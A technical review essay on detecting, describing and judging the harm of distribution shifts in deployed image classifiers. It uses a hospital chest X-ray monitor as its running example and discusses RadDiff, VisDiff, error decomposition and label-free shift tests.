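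The medical models and the repeated rounds account for most of the improvement. The evidence for cropping is weak, because adding it raised the score only from 45.6% to 47.4%, a gain of one point across 57 pairs. On the hard pairs, a version without cropping that fed back five candidates scored 53.8% for its top five, compared with 30.8% for the full system. With so few pairs, chance alone could move the overall score by about 13 percentage points in either direction. Shen and colleagues also chose the number of rounds using the same pairs, which may have raised the scores slightly.

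Replacing CheXagent's reports with radiologists' reports raised the first-description score only from 47.4% to 50.9%. Shen and colleagues conclude that CheXagent's reports are already good enough for this task. But on the hard pairs the score rose from 23.1% to 42.3%, which suggests otherwise. The comparison unfairly favors the radiologists' reports, however, because the researchers had used those same reports to sort the images, so the text nearly always mentions the answer.

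### Good descriptions far down the list

RadDiff's full list scored 90.4%, almost twice the score of its first description. The proposer therefore usually writes a suitable description, but the verifier often ranks something else above it. The CheXzero row supports this, since changing the verifier tripled the first-description score but left the full-list score at 78.1%, as one would expect if the candidates stayed the same. On VisDiffBench, by contrast, the proposer accounted for most of the performance.

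The full-list score is even more generous than Acc@5 because the lists are long. RadDiff's published lists for three other comparisons contain 19 to 28 descriptions. A grader that wrongly accepts 5% of bad descriptions has a 72% chance of accepting at least one in a list of 25 independent bad descriptions, compared with 23% in a list of five. As in VisDiff's tests, the same model both wrote and graded the descriptions, in this case GPT-4.1-nano.

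An operator also can't benefit from a correct description ranked 17th without knowing it is correct. A second, more accurate verifier could help, but it would have to check the whole list, because the top five often leave out the correct description.

The wording of the candidates may also hurt the ranking. VisDiff prompts for phrases that could caption a single image, but RadDiff often produces comparisons such as "More cases with normal pulmonary vasculature in Group A". No single X-ray can show "more cases", so CheXzero scores the image against words that don't apply to it. Removing those words before scoring would be easy to test.

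Some descriptions are nearly right but contain errors that would matter to a hospital. In one easy pair, feeding tubes had entered the airway in one set and correctly reached the stomach in the other. RadDiff reported more breathing tubes above the point where the windpipe divides. This description correctly identified a difference in tubes but missed that feeding tubes were ending up in patients' lungs.

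### X-rays that a model classified by race

Image classifiers can predict a patient's recorded race from a chest X-ray, although radiologists can't. Shen and colleagues used RadDiff to look for the cues that make this possible. They trained a classifier on 15,000 X-rays, 5,000 each from White, Asian and Black patients, and it reached about 75% accuracy. They then selected the images it classified with more than 95% confidence and compared the White group with the Asian group.

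RadDiff's descriptions of the White group included large hiatal hernias, where part of the stomach has moved into the chest, and the positions of breathing tubes and implanted ports for delivering drugs. Its descriptions of the Asian group included "well-expanded lungs" and "no focal consolidation or pneumothorax". Seven of the top ten descriptions for the Asian group were of normal findings, compared with none for the White group. Shen and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies largely on non-biological differences, such as how hospitals place devices, and that it underdiagnoses Asian patients.

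The comparison suggests that the two groups of images differ in devices and in how often the findings are normal. It doesn't show underdiagnosis, which *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines as falsely claiming that a patient is healthy, because the classifier in this experiment predicts race and makes no diagnoses. The Asian patients in the sample may have been healthier or younger. Shen and colleagues matched patients by age and sex when they compared pneumonia survivors with non-survivors, but they don't describe doing so for this comparison.

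The comparison also can't show which cues the classifier uses. Ports might appear more often in White patients' images without affecting the classifier's output. A direct test would be to erase the ports from the images and check whether the predictions change.

Classifiers that predict race from medical images may rely mainly on cues other than findings. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports that models using only diagnostic labels predicted race much less accurately than models using the images, and that body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55. A list of findings therefore probably explains only a small part of what classifiers detect. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites evidence that the signal is spread over the whole image, that a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey is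 enough to predict race, and that the angle of the X-ray contributes a lot. RadDiff could name the angle, but a captioning model is unlikely to report a slight difference in the distribution of greys.

The full list for the Asian group also has descriptions that fit poorly together. The first describes more small pneumothoraces (air between the lung and the chest wall), and the second describes more images without pneumothorax. Both could be true if larger pneumothoraces were rarer, but a verifier that handles "no" badly could produce the same list. Another entry reads "Increased lung volumes, including low lung volumes".

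### Medical models at other hospitals

CheXzero's developers trained it on MIMIC-CXR, which is also the source of RadDiffBench's images, so the benchmark doesn't show how well the system would work on images from other sources. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, tested CheXagent on six findings in MIMIC-CXR and two other collections: OpenI, from the United States, and PadChest, from Spain.

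CheXagent's false-positive rate for pleural effusion was 17.5 percentage points higher on MIMIC-CXR than on OpenI. If new X-ray machines raised its false-positive rate at a hospital by that much, and 90% of the patients had no effusion, the share of patients who appeared to have one would rise by almost 16 percentage points.

On PadChest, CheXagent missed every positive case for five of the six findings, and 89% of cases of the sixth, an enlarged heart. Some of these misses may be due to the labels, because different software extracted them from each collection's reports. Some findings also had only a handful of positive cases. But when Yu and colleagues used the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" instead of its final answer, it separated positive from negative cases with an AUROC of 0.69. A hospital that uses CheXagent to check candidates should therefore keep the probabilities.

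A model can also answer plausibly without using the image much. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues asked eight open-weight systems yes/no questions about X-rays, then repeated each question with another patient's X-ray. LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. Three other image-and-text models did respond to the image, but when the new X-ray changed the correct answer, they left about half of their originally correct answers unchanged.

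As a verifier, LLaVA-Med would report that every finding was equally common in both data sets, so it would produce no false descriptions but miss every real change. A verifier with constant error rates multiplies the true difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was between 0.23 and 0.31 for the other three models, as estimated from the replaced images. A true difference of 0.05 would shrink to between 0.011 and 0.015, and detecting it would take more than ten times as many images as with a perfect verifier. Pacemakers are probably easier to recognise than most of the findings in this test. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists were right 86% and 82% of the time, and the systems between 50% and 73%.

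Medical embeddings may have a related weakness, because they can encode where an image came from as well as what it shows. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur, 2026) found that simple classifiers could recover information about an image's source from its embedding. An embedding verifier could therefore give a description a higher score because of how images from a particular source look. However, the researchers took the source labels from how the files were organised, not from confirmed hospital names, and they tested their own small models, not CheXzero.

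### Rare anatomy

Models that have learned what bodies usually look like may describe typical anatomy even when the image shows something else. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 images of unusual anatomy and 100 comparable images of typical anatomy. The questions, such as how many kidneys are visible or which side of the body the heart points to, required little medical knowledge.

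| Group | Typical anatomy | Unusual anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 models, average | 71% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 44% |
| Three medical students, average | 91% | 83% |

Most wrong answers described normal anatomy. When a patient had one fused kidney, the models reported two in 96% of cases. Scaling Qwen3-VL from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters raised its accuracy on unusual anatomy only from 25.0% to 25.9%. Telling models that the image might show a rare condition usually raised accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points, which left most of the gap. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

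The same habit could hide a technical fault. About one person in 10,000 has mirrored organs, with the heart pointing to the right. If a software update flipped the hospital's X-rays horizontally, every patient would appear to have this condition. Mayer and colleagues found that most models still placed the heart on the left in mirrored patients, though they had only four such images. A captioning model with this bias would write normal reports on the flipped images, giving the proposer no evidence of the change.

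Asking a general question about abnormalities doesn't solve this. When the researchers asked whether anything in an image was atypical, models flagged most images of both kinds. Gemini 2.5 Pro explained its answers best, but it named the relevant anomaly in only 34% of the unusual images it flagged.

### From benchmark pairs to successive months

RadDiffBench tests a much easier problem than explaining the June alarm. Each pair of image sets is built around a known finding, so nearly every image in a set shows the condition that defines it. In the hospital example, pacemakers rise from 4% to 9% of images while other things also change. The benchmark does not compare consecutive periods at one hospital or measure how often RadDiff reports a difference when none exists.

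Shen and colleagues' comparison of COVID-19 patients by age more closely resembles the arrival of the geriatric clinic's patients. RadDiff described overinflated lungs and signs of fluid congestion as more common in patients over 60 than in patients aged 40 or under. These are plausible effects of age and long-term illness, so the system may be able to describe a change in patients' ages without being given that information. But the test compared two separate age groups, whereas the patients seen in two different months would be partly similar.

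RadDiff is less suited to detecting changes in equipment. Only one benchmark pair clearly concerns how the images were taken, contrasting single views with examinations that include a side view. The prompt for the cropping stage also includes instructions to "Eliminate false positives or artifacts" and to prioritise diagnostically relevant features. A proposer that follows these instructions would leave out the dark borders from the new machines. A hospital should remove these instructions and run a separate search for changes in image quality and format.

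Researchers have studied scanner changes mostly to detect them or predict their effects. On mammograms, Roschewitz and colleagues found that a test on the classifier's outputs detected 25% of scanner changes with 250 examinations, while nearly all the tests on image features detected at least 80%. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) reports that scanner changes affected the performance of chest X-ray classifiers more than demographic changes did. For *AdverX-Ray* (2025), researchers repeatedly X-rayed a clock at different radiation doses, which changed the fine detail in the images. None of these studies tested whether a system could describe the change in words.

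PadChest would allow such a test, because it records which of two scanners took each image. A researcher could make one scanner more common in the second data set, keep patients' ages and diagnoses similar across the two sets, and check whether RadDiff describes a visible effect of the scanner or reports a medical difference that isn't there.

The closest test on data that arrive over time uses text. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let a language model propose new concepts while monitoring is under way. One of their three data sets comes from a clinical AI scribe, which drafts medical notes. Before each new item arrives, the monitor chooses a concept f from the earlier items. It then computes

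r = f(new item) − (average f on a fixed calibration set)

M_new = (1 + M_old)(1 + λr),

where M starts at 0 and λ limits how much one item can change the total. If f is 1 for an X-ray with a pacemaker and 0 otherwise, and 4% of the calibration images show one, r is 0.96 for each new image with a pacemaker and −0.04 for each without. With no shift, r averages about zero. If pacemakers rise to 9%, it averages 0.05, which is the prevalence difference, and M tends to grow. An alarm threshold of 1,000 gives an average of at least about 1,000 items before a false alarm, provided that the calibration set is large enough and plays no part in choosing the concepts.

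When the change was limited to a few nameable concepts, this method detected it faster than monitors that used a preset measure or learned from embeddings. It also produced a description of the change at the same time as the alarm. But a change in the verifier's error rates could set off a false alarm.

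## Deciding whether a described shift is harmful

Suppose the hospital confirms, with human labels, that June's images include more bedside X-rays, which staff take with a portable machine when a patient is too ill to stand. The hospital still doesn't know whether the classifier now makes more mistakes. That depends on how well the classifier handles bedside images, which the description doesn't cover.

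### Two ways for the error to rise

Divide the images into groups that don't overlap, such as standing and bedside. For each group g, let p_g be its share of the reference data and q_g its share of the deployment data. Let r_g and r′_g be the classifier's error rates on the group before and after the shift. The total error is Σ p_g r_g before and Σ q_g r′_g after. Taking the difference, then adding and subtracting Σ q_g r_g, gives

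change in error = Σ (q_g − p_g) r_g + Σ q_g (r′_g − r_g).

The first sum is the mix effect, the change in error caused by different proportions of each kind of image, with the error rates held at their old values. The second is the within-group effect, the change caused by the classifier doing better or worse on the same kind of image.

Suppose the classifier is wrong on 5% of standing images and 20% of bedside images, and bedside images rise from 10% to 40% of the total.

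| Group | Error rate | Share before | Share in June | Contribution before | Contribution in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 5% | 90% | 60% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Bedside | 20% | 10% | 40% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| All images | | 100% | 100% | 6.5% | 11.0% |

The error rises by 4.5 percentage points although the classifier is exactly as good on each kind of image as before. When there are only two groups, images that fit a description and images that don't, the mix effect simplifies to

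Δ(s) × (error on images that fit − error on images that don't),

which here is 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.045. A large prevalence difference therefore does no harm if the two error rates are equal. If the new machines print a text marker on every image and the classifier ignores it, the marker has a prevalence difference of 1, the highest possible, and adds nothing to the error. The rise in pacemakers, at 0.05, would add one percentage point if the classifier were wrong 20 percentage points more often on images that show one. A list in order of prevalence difference is not in order of harm.

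If the error on bedside images also rises from 20% to 25%, the within-group effect adds 0.4 × 5 = 2 points and the total error reaches 13%. The split between the mix effect and the within-group effect is partly a convention. It is equally valid to apply the new error rates to the change in proportions and the old proportions to the change in error rates, which makes the mix effect 6 of the 6.5 points instead of 4.5.

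A shift can also be harmful without changing the images. Suppose radiologists adopt a stricter rule for pneumonia in June, which changes the correct label of 3% of all images from pneumonia to healthy. If the classifier still labels all of those images pneumonia, its error rate rises by 3 percentage points. A system that compares images would find no shift to describe, because the images and their proportions stay the same.

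Error rates treat all mistakes alike, but a hospital will usually consider a missed pneumonia worse than a false alarm. It could assign a loss of 1 to a miss and 0.1 to a false alarm, then use the average loss in the same formula in place of the error rate. Someone also has to decide how large a rise in average loss is acceptable. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) call a shift harmful only if it raises the average loss by more than a tolerance the user sets in advance.

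How serious a change looks to people is a poor guide to whether it harms a model. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on corrupted ones, counting a corruption as harmful if it raised the error by more than 10 percentage points. Moving the digit within the image was arguably the mildest corruption to the human eye, but it was the only one that was consistently harmful. A description such as "the digit is slightly off-centre" would worry few readers. Some shifts even improve accuracy. In a simulation with two classes, the same change in class proportions could raise or lower the error, depending on the original proportions.

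### Checking matching reference images

The easiest test uses labels the hospital already has. The verifier finds the reference images that fit the description, and the hospital compares the classifier's error on those images with its error on the rest. The difference in error, combined with the difference in prevalence, gives the mix effect.

Dunlap and colleagues ran a test of this kind on two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They used VisDiff to compare the images that both classifiers got wrong with those they got right. The top two descriptions were "humanized object items" and "people interacting with objects". To check whether people made a difference, they used a separate object detector to find which images contained people. They kept only the classes in which about half the images showed a person, so that a few difficult classes with many people couldn't produce the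 result.

| Classifier | Accuracy with people | Accuracy without people |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.24% | 69.96% |
| ResNet-101 | 68.75% | 72.30% |
| Both combined | 74.86% | 77.32% |

The description was right about where the classifiers do worse, but the effect is small. If the share of photographs with people rose by 30 percentage points, the mix effect would lower ResNet-50's accuracy by about 0.8 points. The comparison doesn't show that people cause the errors, since photographs with people may be more cluttered. This matters little for predicting a mix effect, as long as the new photographs with people are cluttered too.

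This test is unreliable for anything that was rare in the reference data. Only 30 of the hospital's 1,500 old images (2%) have a dark border. If the classifier gets two of the 30 wrong, its true error rate on such images could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 22%. The test also assumes that old error rates still apply. The geriatric clinic's bedside patients may be harder to diagnose than those in the validation set, and only labels from June can show that.

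### Labelling images from June

A radiologist could label 100 of June's bedside images and 100 of its standing images. If the classifier's error rates are 20% on bedside images and 5% on standing images, the difference would have a z-score of about 3.3, so the labels would probably confirm that bedside images are the problem.

Finding out whether the classifier has become worse on bedside images is much harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in error from 20% to 25%, the hospital would need about 1,100 labelled bedside images from each period, and it has only 600 from June. A small labelled sample can therefore rule out a severe decline within a group, but not a moderate one.

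Choosing the images by description makes the estimate of the overall error rate only slightly more precise. The standard error is 2.1 percentage points with 100 labels from each group and 2.2 with 200 labels chosen at random. The description helps more when a group is rare. A random sample of 200 June images would contain about 18 with pacemakers, while the verifier can pick out 100 for the radiologist to label.

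Some labels arrive without extra work, when later tests confirm or rule out pneumonia. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their monitor for labels that come in over time. From the reference data, it computes an upper confidence bound U on the old error. After each new label, it updates a lower confidence bound L on the new error, and it raises an alarm when

L > U + tolerance.

The lower bound stays valid no matter how often the monitor checks it, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. The method makes no assumption about which kind of shift occurred, so it can detect a shift caused by a stricter rule for pneumonia as well as one caused by a new machine.

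But the monitor needs many labels to detect a small rise in error. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, the upper bound from 1,000 labelled reference items was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error. With the same margin and a tolerance of one point, the hospital's threshold would be 6.5 + 2.5 + 1 = 10%. If June's true error were 11%, the monitor would need several thousand labels before its lower bound passed 10%.

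*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also defines harm as error above an acceptable level and limits false alarms. It monitors for harm using prediction-powered inference, the family of methods that can also correct a verifier's counts.

### Changing the described feature

A description also suggests an experiment, which is to change the feature it names and see whether the classifier's prediction changes.

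In 2022, Zhong and colleagues applied their system to a popular collection of spam and ordinary text messages. It produced the description "has a higher number of hyperlinks" for the spam. They then took a classifier that was 99% accurate on this collection and gave it ten messages about their own research, all with links. It classified all ten as spam. After they removed the links, it classified all ten as ordinary.

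Only the link in each message changed, so the link must have caused the change in the result. The ten messages were not a random sample, and even for a random sample, ten out of ten would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 70%. The experiment also shows how a classifier can be 99% accurate on one collection and still fail badly elsewhere. Links were a good sign of spam in this collection, but the same classifier would block much of the mail in an office where colleagues send each other links all day. For links, a simple search for web addresses is a better verifier than a language model. Zhong and colleagues found that their verifier recognised links less reliably than a fixed rule did.

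At the hospital, an engineer could crop the dark borders from June's images and rerun the classifier. Adding borders to reference images would be more informative, because the engineer knows their correct diagnoses and could measure the error directly. This would also solve the problem of having only 30 old images with borders. Editing images doesn't work for every shift, since nobody can convincingly edit a 50-year-old's chest X-ray to look like an 85-year-old's.

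An edit can also affect a classifier in unintended ways. Erasing a pacemaker leaves an altered patch of image, and the classifier may respond to the patch. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, deal with this by comparing each edit with a control. They study models that answer whether a photograph shows a certain object, and they measure how much each model relies on cues such as text in the image. One edit pastes in a sentence that denies the object is there, and the control pastes in a sentence that agrees it is. A model's reliance on the cue is its error rate after the misleading edit minus its error rate after the control edit. They then predict the model's error on new data as

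predicted error = error on source data + Σ_j R_j d_j,

where R_j is the model's reliance on cue j and d_j is the share of new questions on which that cue suggests the wrong answer.

A common cue can still cause few errors, because it does so only when it misleads the classifier. Suppose bedside images carry the word "PORTABLE" and the classifier treats it as a sign of pneumonia, because patients who can't stand are often very ill. The word misleads the classifier only when a bedside patient doesn't have pneumonia. If 60% of bedside patients don't, the misleading cases rise from 6% to 24% of all images as bedside images rise from 10% to 40%. A reliance of 0.25 would then add 0.25 × 0.18 = 4.5 percentage points to the error rate, which is the entire increase from 6.5% to 11%.

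For photographs, there is good evidence that measured reliance predicts real errors. Across nine models that Mohammad and Younis had not used to design the score, reliance on pasted words had a rank correlation of 0.93 with how often real stickers on objects misled the models. They also used the predicted errors to choose between models for new data on which most questions were misleading. On two collections of photographs, choosing this way rather than by error on the source data lowered the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8%. On a third collection, it brought no such improvement, contrary to their prediction. They compared different models rather than monitoring one model over time, and they needed 650 to 1,200 labelled items from the new data to estimate d_j.

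A model's reliance on one cue also reveals little about its reliance on another. Models that relied heavily on pasted text relied, if anything, slightly less on the surrounding scene. So the hospital would have to test the classifier separately for each feature named in the descriptions.

Feature attributions estimate how much each input contributed to a classifier's prediction, but unchanged attributions do not show that a shift is harmless. They can stay the same even when the prediction becomes wrong. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added noise to tables of data on subjects such as credit and crime, and found cases in which false positives rose sharply for some groups of people while the attributions stayed the same.

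### "Photos taken from Instagram"

The best-known shift that VisDiff has described, between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, shows how hard it is to tell whether a described difference causes errors. Researchers built ImageNetV2 in 2019 as a new test set for ImageNet classifiers, repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. Classifiers were 11% to 14% less accurate on it than on the original test set.

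When Dunlap and colleagues compared all of ImageNetV2 with ImageNet, the top description was "photos taken from Instagram". They conjectured that a difference in dates contributed to the drop in accuracy. All of ImageNet's images are from before 2012, but some of ImageNetV2's are from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram grew from 50 million to 300 million users. Comparisons within single classes gave the conjecture some support. ImageNetV2's dining table images had more "people posing for a picture", and its horizontal bar images included gymnasts at the 2012 Olympics.

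The candidates for ImageNetV2 came from Flickr, so the description can't be true of most of the images. At most, they look like Instagram photos. The higher number of people can't explain much of the drop. ResNet-50 was only 2.7 points less accurate on images with people, so even adding a person to every photograph would account for about a quarter of an 11-point drop. Other features of Instagram-style photos might matter more, but somebody would have to measure the classifiers' accuracy on such photos to find out.

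Three years before VisDiff, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to something else. The makers of ImageNet and ImageNetV2 showed candidate images to online workers and asked which ones matched a label, such as "throne". An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it. Classifiers do better on images with high selection frequencies, so the makers of ImageNetV2 tried to match the frequencies in the original.

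They measured each frequency with only about ten workers, so the measurements were noisy. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of trick coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that land heads each time, the two piles have identical records, but the fair coins are still fair. In the same way, many images that entered ImageNetV2 with a high measured frequency had a lower true frequency and scored high by chance.

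Engstrom and colleagues measured the selection frequencies again with 40 workers per image. The original measurements had averaged 71% for ImageNet and 73% for ImageNetV2. The new ones averaged 85.2% and 80.7%, so ImageNetV2's images were harder to recognise. They then estimated how accurate classifiers would be on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies matched ImageNet's. The difference in frequencies explained 8.1 percentage points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy, leaving a drop of 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

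This is a mix effect, calculated by grouping images by selection frequency and using accuracies from the new data. The estimate depends on a statistical model of the true frequencies, but two simpler methods also explained more than half of the drop. Using the new measurements, 5.7 points remained unexplained without further correction and 4.6 points with a standard correction for bias.

Some of the remaining 3.6 points could still come from Instagram-style photos, or from classifiers that researchers had tuned too closely to ImageNet's test set. The effects of photo style and selection frequency may overlap, if workers found Instagram-style photos harder to match to a label. Comparing the classifiers' accuracy on Instagram-style and other photos with the same selection frequency would separate the two effects.

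VisDiff could hardly have found the main explanation, because it compares images without their labels, and selection frequency depends on both the image and its label. A clear picture of an ornate chair may still be a doubtful example of a throne. The hospital could face the same problem if its June data included more borderline cases on which radiologists disagree. The error would rise, but the captions might not differ.

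### Tests that use no labels

Labels often arrive late or not at all, so researchers have looked for signs of harm in the unlabelled data. An ordinary shift alarm isn't enough, because tests on the inputs are independent of the model's performance and can raise an alarm when performance hasn't declined (*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, 2025).

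Detectron, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, introduced, looks for images on which the training data leave the answer open. At the hospital, it would work as follows:

1. Train a new classifier to fit the original training data as well as the deployed one does, but to contradict the deployed one on as many June images as possible. A single correct answer on the training data counts for more than contradicting every June image.
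2. Set aside the June images on which the two classifiers disagree, and train another classifier on the rest, up to five times. Record the share of June images that any of them contradicted.
3. Do the same for 100 random samples of reference images that the classifier has not seen.
4. Raise an alarm if the share for June is higher than in 95 of the 100 reference samples.

If June's images resemble the training data, another classifier can't disagree with the deployed one on many of them without also becoming less accurate on the training data. If the images are very different, it can, which suggests that the deployed classifier's predictions on them are unreliable. A second version of the test measures how uncertain the classifiers' combined predictions are.

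Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three shifts that lower accuracy. The table compares how often this second version and the best of seven other methods detected each shift, all at a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Shift (2022) | 10 items, Detectron / best other | 50 items, Detectron / best other |
|---|---|---|
| New collection of small photographs | 35% / 33% | 92% / 74% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 97% / 42% | 100% / 89% |
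| Heart patients at other hospitals | 45% / 15% | 100% / 98% |

Detectron's ability to detect a shift from ten images is impressive, but all three shifts tested were harmful, and the false alarm rate was measured on data with no shift. The results therefore don't show that Detectron avoids flagging harmless shifts. The accompanying theorem also proves only that enough disagreement implies a shift in the inputs, not that the error has risen.

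*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called D3M. D3M learns a range of plausible versions of the classifier's last layer instead of training new classifiers. It draws many versions at random, finds the one that disagrees most with the classifier's usual predictions on the new data, and compares that disagreement with values from reference samples. It needs no training data after deployment, which helps when privacy rules forbid keeping patients' records. Nguyen and colleagues report few false alarms under harmless shifts and detection rates competitive with other methods, including on hospital records used to predict deaths within 14 days.

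D3M's guarantees hold only under assumptions about the shift and the true labels. Because only the last layer varies, the sampled versions tend to make the same predictions, so the researchers add extra randomness to make them differ. If the earlier layers turn an unfamiliar kind of image into familiar-looking features, the versions may all give the same wrong answer.

Any method that works without labels must make some assumptions. If two hospitals have identical images but only one has adopted the stricter rule for pneumonia, a test that uses only the images and the classifier's predictions must give the same result for both, even though the error has risen at only one. Detectron therefore assumes that the relation between image and diagnosis stays fixed.

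Other methods estimate the error rate from the classifier's confidence. If its probabilities are accurate, an image it gives a 90% chance of pneumonia has a 10% chance of being misclassified, and averaging these chances across images estimates the error rate. But a misleading cue can make a classifier confident in a wrong answer. Mohammad and Younis found that when pasted text stated that a visible object was absent, choosing the most confident model gave an error rate more than 40 percentage points higher than the best model's.

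### How the source of a shift changes the estimate

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that estimates can fail even when the change in the data is easy to see. Its example is a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. Customers appear less active in the data, either because they are listening less, and so are more likely to cancel, or because a database fault has replaced some activity counts with zero and the customers haven't changed. "Shows little activity" accurately describes the records in both cases.

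They compared two ways of reproducing the shift on old data with known outcomes. Importance weighting gives more weight to old customers with little activity, in proportion to the density ratio. It therefore estimates the mix effect and assumes the within-group effect is zero. Optimal transport instead changes the old customers' activity to match the new data and keeps their outcomes. The table gives the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which measures accuracy from 0 to 1.

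| What changed (2026) | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers were less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault erased activity counts | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for one source and did worse than assuming no change for the other. When both changes happened together, neither method helped. To solve this, Leest and colleagues use records of what went wrong in the data pipeline, reproduce the fault and the change in customers separately, and then combine them. In tests with simulated faults, this generally gave better estimates.

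The hospital has the same difficulty with a description such as "dark, low-contrast image". If June's patients are heavier, the engineer can estimate the error fairly well from old images of heavy patients. If a new export setting darkens every image, the engineer should apply that setting to old images of all kinds. The engineer can't determine the cause from the description alone, but can use it to decide what to look for in the machines' settings and the patients' records.

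### Using a description with a label-free test

A description can make a label-free test more specific. Detectron gives one result for a whole set of images, but it needs only a few dozen, so the hospital could run it separately on June's 135 images with pacemakers and on its bedside images. The hospital should compare each group with reference images of the same kind. Bedside images are harder to classify in any month, so comparing them with images of standing patients could raise an alarm even if nothing had changed. Testing several groups requires a correction for multiple tests.

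A description also lets a radiologist judge whether a test's assumptions are reasonable. A dark border doesn't change what counts as pneumonia, so a label-free test that assumes a fixed relation between image and diagnosis is suitable. If the description mentions faint patches in the lungs, the radiologist may know that colleagues have recently begun to interpret such patches differently. In that case, the hospital needs new labels, whatever the test's result.

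When a label-free test raises an alarm but no description accounts for it, the images on which the classifiers disagree most are good candidates for labelling. If the test raises no alarm for a group that a description has identified, the hospital can give that group lower priority, but it should still label a few of the images in case all the classifiers make the same mistake.

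## What operators can do with a description

A description is worth producing only if it leads the hospital to a better decision than the alarm and a page of example images would. There is little evidence that monitoring of any kind works in practice. Among the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 78 present an approach or a tool. Of these, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine report tests in live use. The closest evidence on how people interpret groups of images comes from slice discovery.

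### What people conclude from example images

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people can describe a slice from pictures alone. Fifteen computer science students, all with some background in machine learning or computer vision, each looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs. Every photograph in a group contained the same kind of object, such as a giraffe or a train, and a red border marked those where a model had failed to detect it. Four groups came from Domino, four from another slice discovery method called PlaneSpot, and four were random samples of the model's errors. The students didn't know which method had produced each group.

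For each group, the students described a kind of photograph on which they thought the model did worse, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers collected up to 40 photographs that fit the description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if this accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than the model's accuracy on that object in general. They found enough photographs to test 136 of the 180 descriptions.

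| Source of the photographs (2023) | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fit the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong, and the students had no easy way to tell which. Descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices.

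The explanation Johnson and colleagues suggest is that slice discovery methods look for errors, so a slice may contain the few failures from a large group that the model usually handles well. A technician who sees 20 misclassified bedside X-rays, but not the hundreds the classifier got right, could likewise conclude that it fails on bedside images.

The students also often disagreed. Three of them saw each group, and for the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, all three gave the same description only 25% of the time and three different ones 30% of the time. This supports using a written description, which at least gives everyone the same statement to check. But none of the students received a machine-written description, so the study doesn't show that one would have helped. In the earlier comparison on clusters of Wikipedia text, a person's descriptions and a system's were about equally accurate.

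### Experts using written explanations

Yan and colleagues gave written explanations to six researchers and engineers who work on driver assistance and autonomous driving. After a ten-minute tutorial, each participant used VISLIX for 30 minutes. They generally liked it, though two found the explanations could be superficial. Nobody used a version without the text, so the study can't show how much the text contributed.

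A language model summarised explanations of individual photographs and wrote that a dog detector had mistaken towels, pillows and furniture for parts of dogs. Yan and colleagues think it more likely that the detector had found only part of each dog, or that towels and pillows had partly hidden the dogs. The explanations were mostly sound, but the language model seems to have connected their details wrongly. An engineer who believed the summary might collect more pictures of pillows instead of the pictures of partly hidden dogs that the detector needed.

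In another case, an expert suspected that snow was causing problems for a car detector. A search for cars in snow returned five false detections and eight missed cars. VISLIX calculated a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27 for this group, and the expert concluded that snow-covered cars and low visibility can affect the detector. However, the search covers only errors, and VISLIX then adds correct detections that look similar. The two figures imply that it added three, since 3/(3 + 5) = 0.38 and 3/(3 + 8) = 0.27. A fair test would have started from all photographs of cars in snow, including those the detector handled well.

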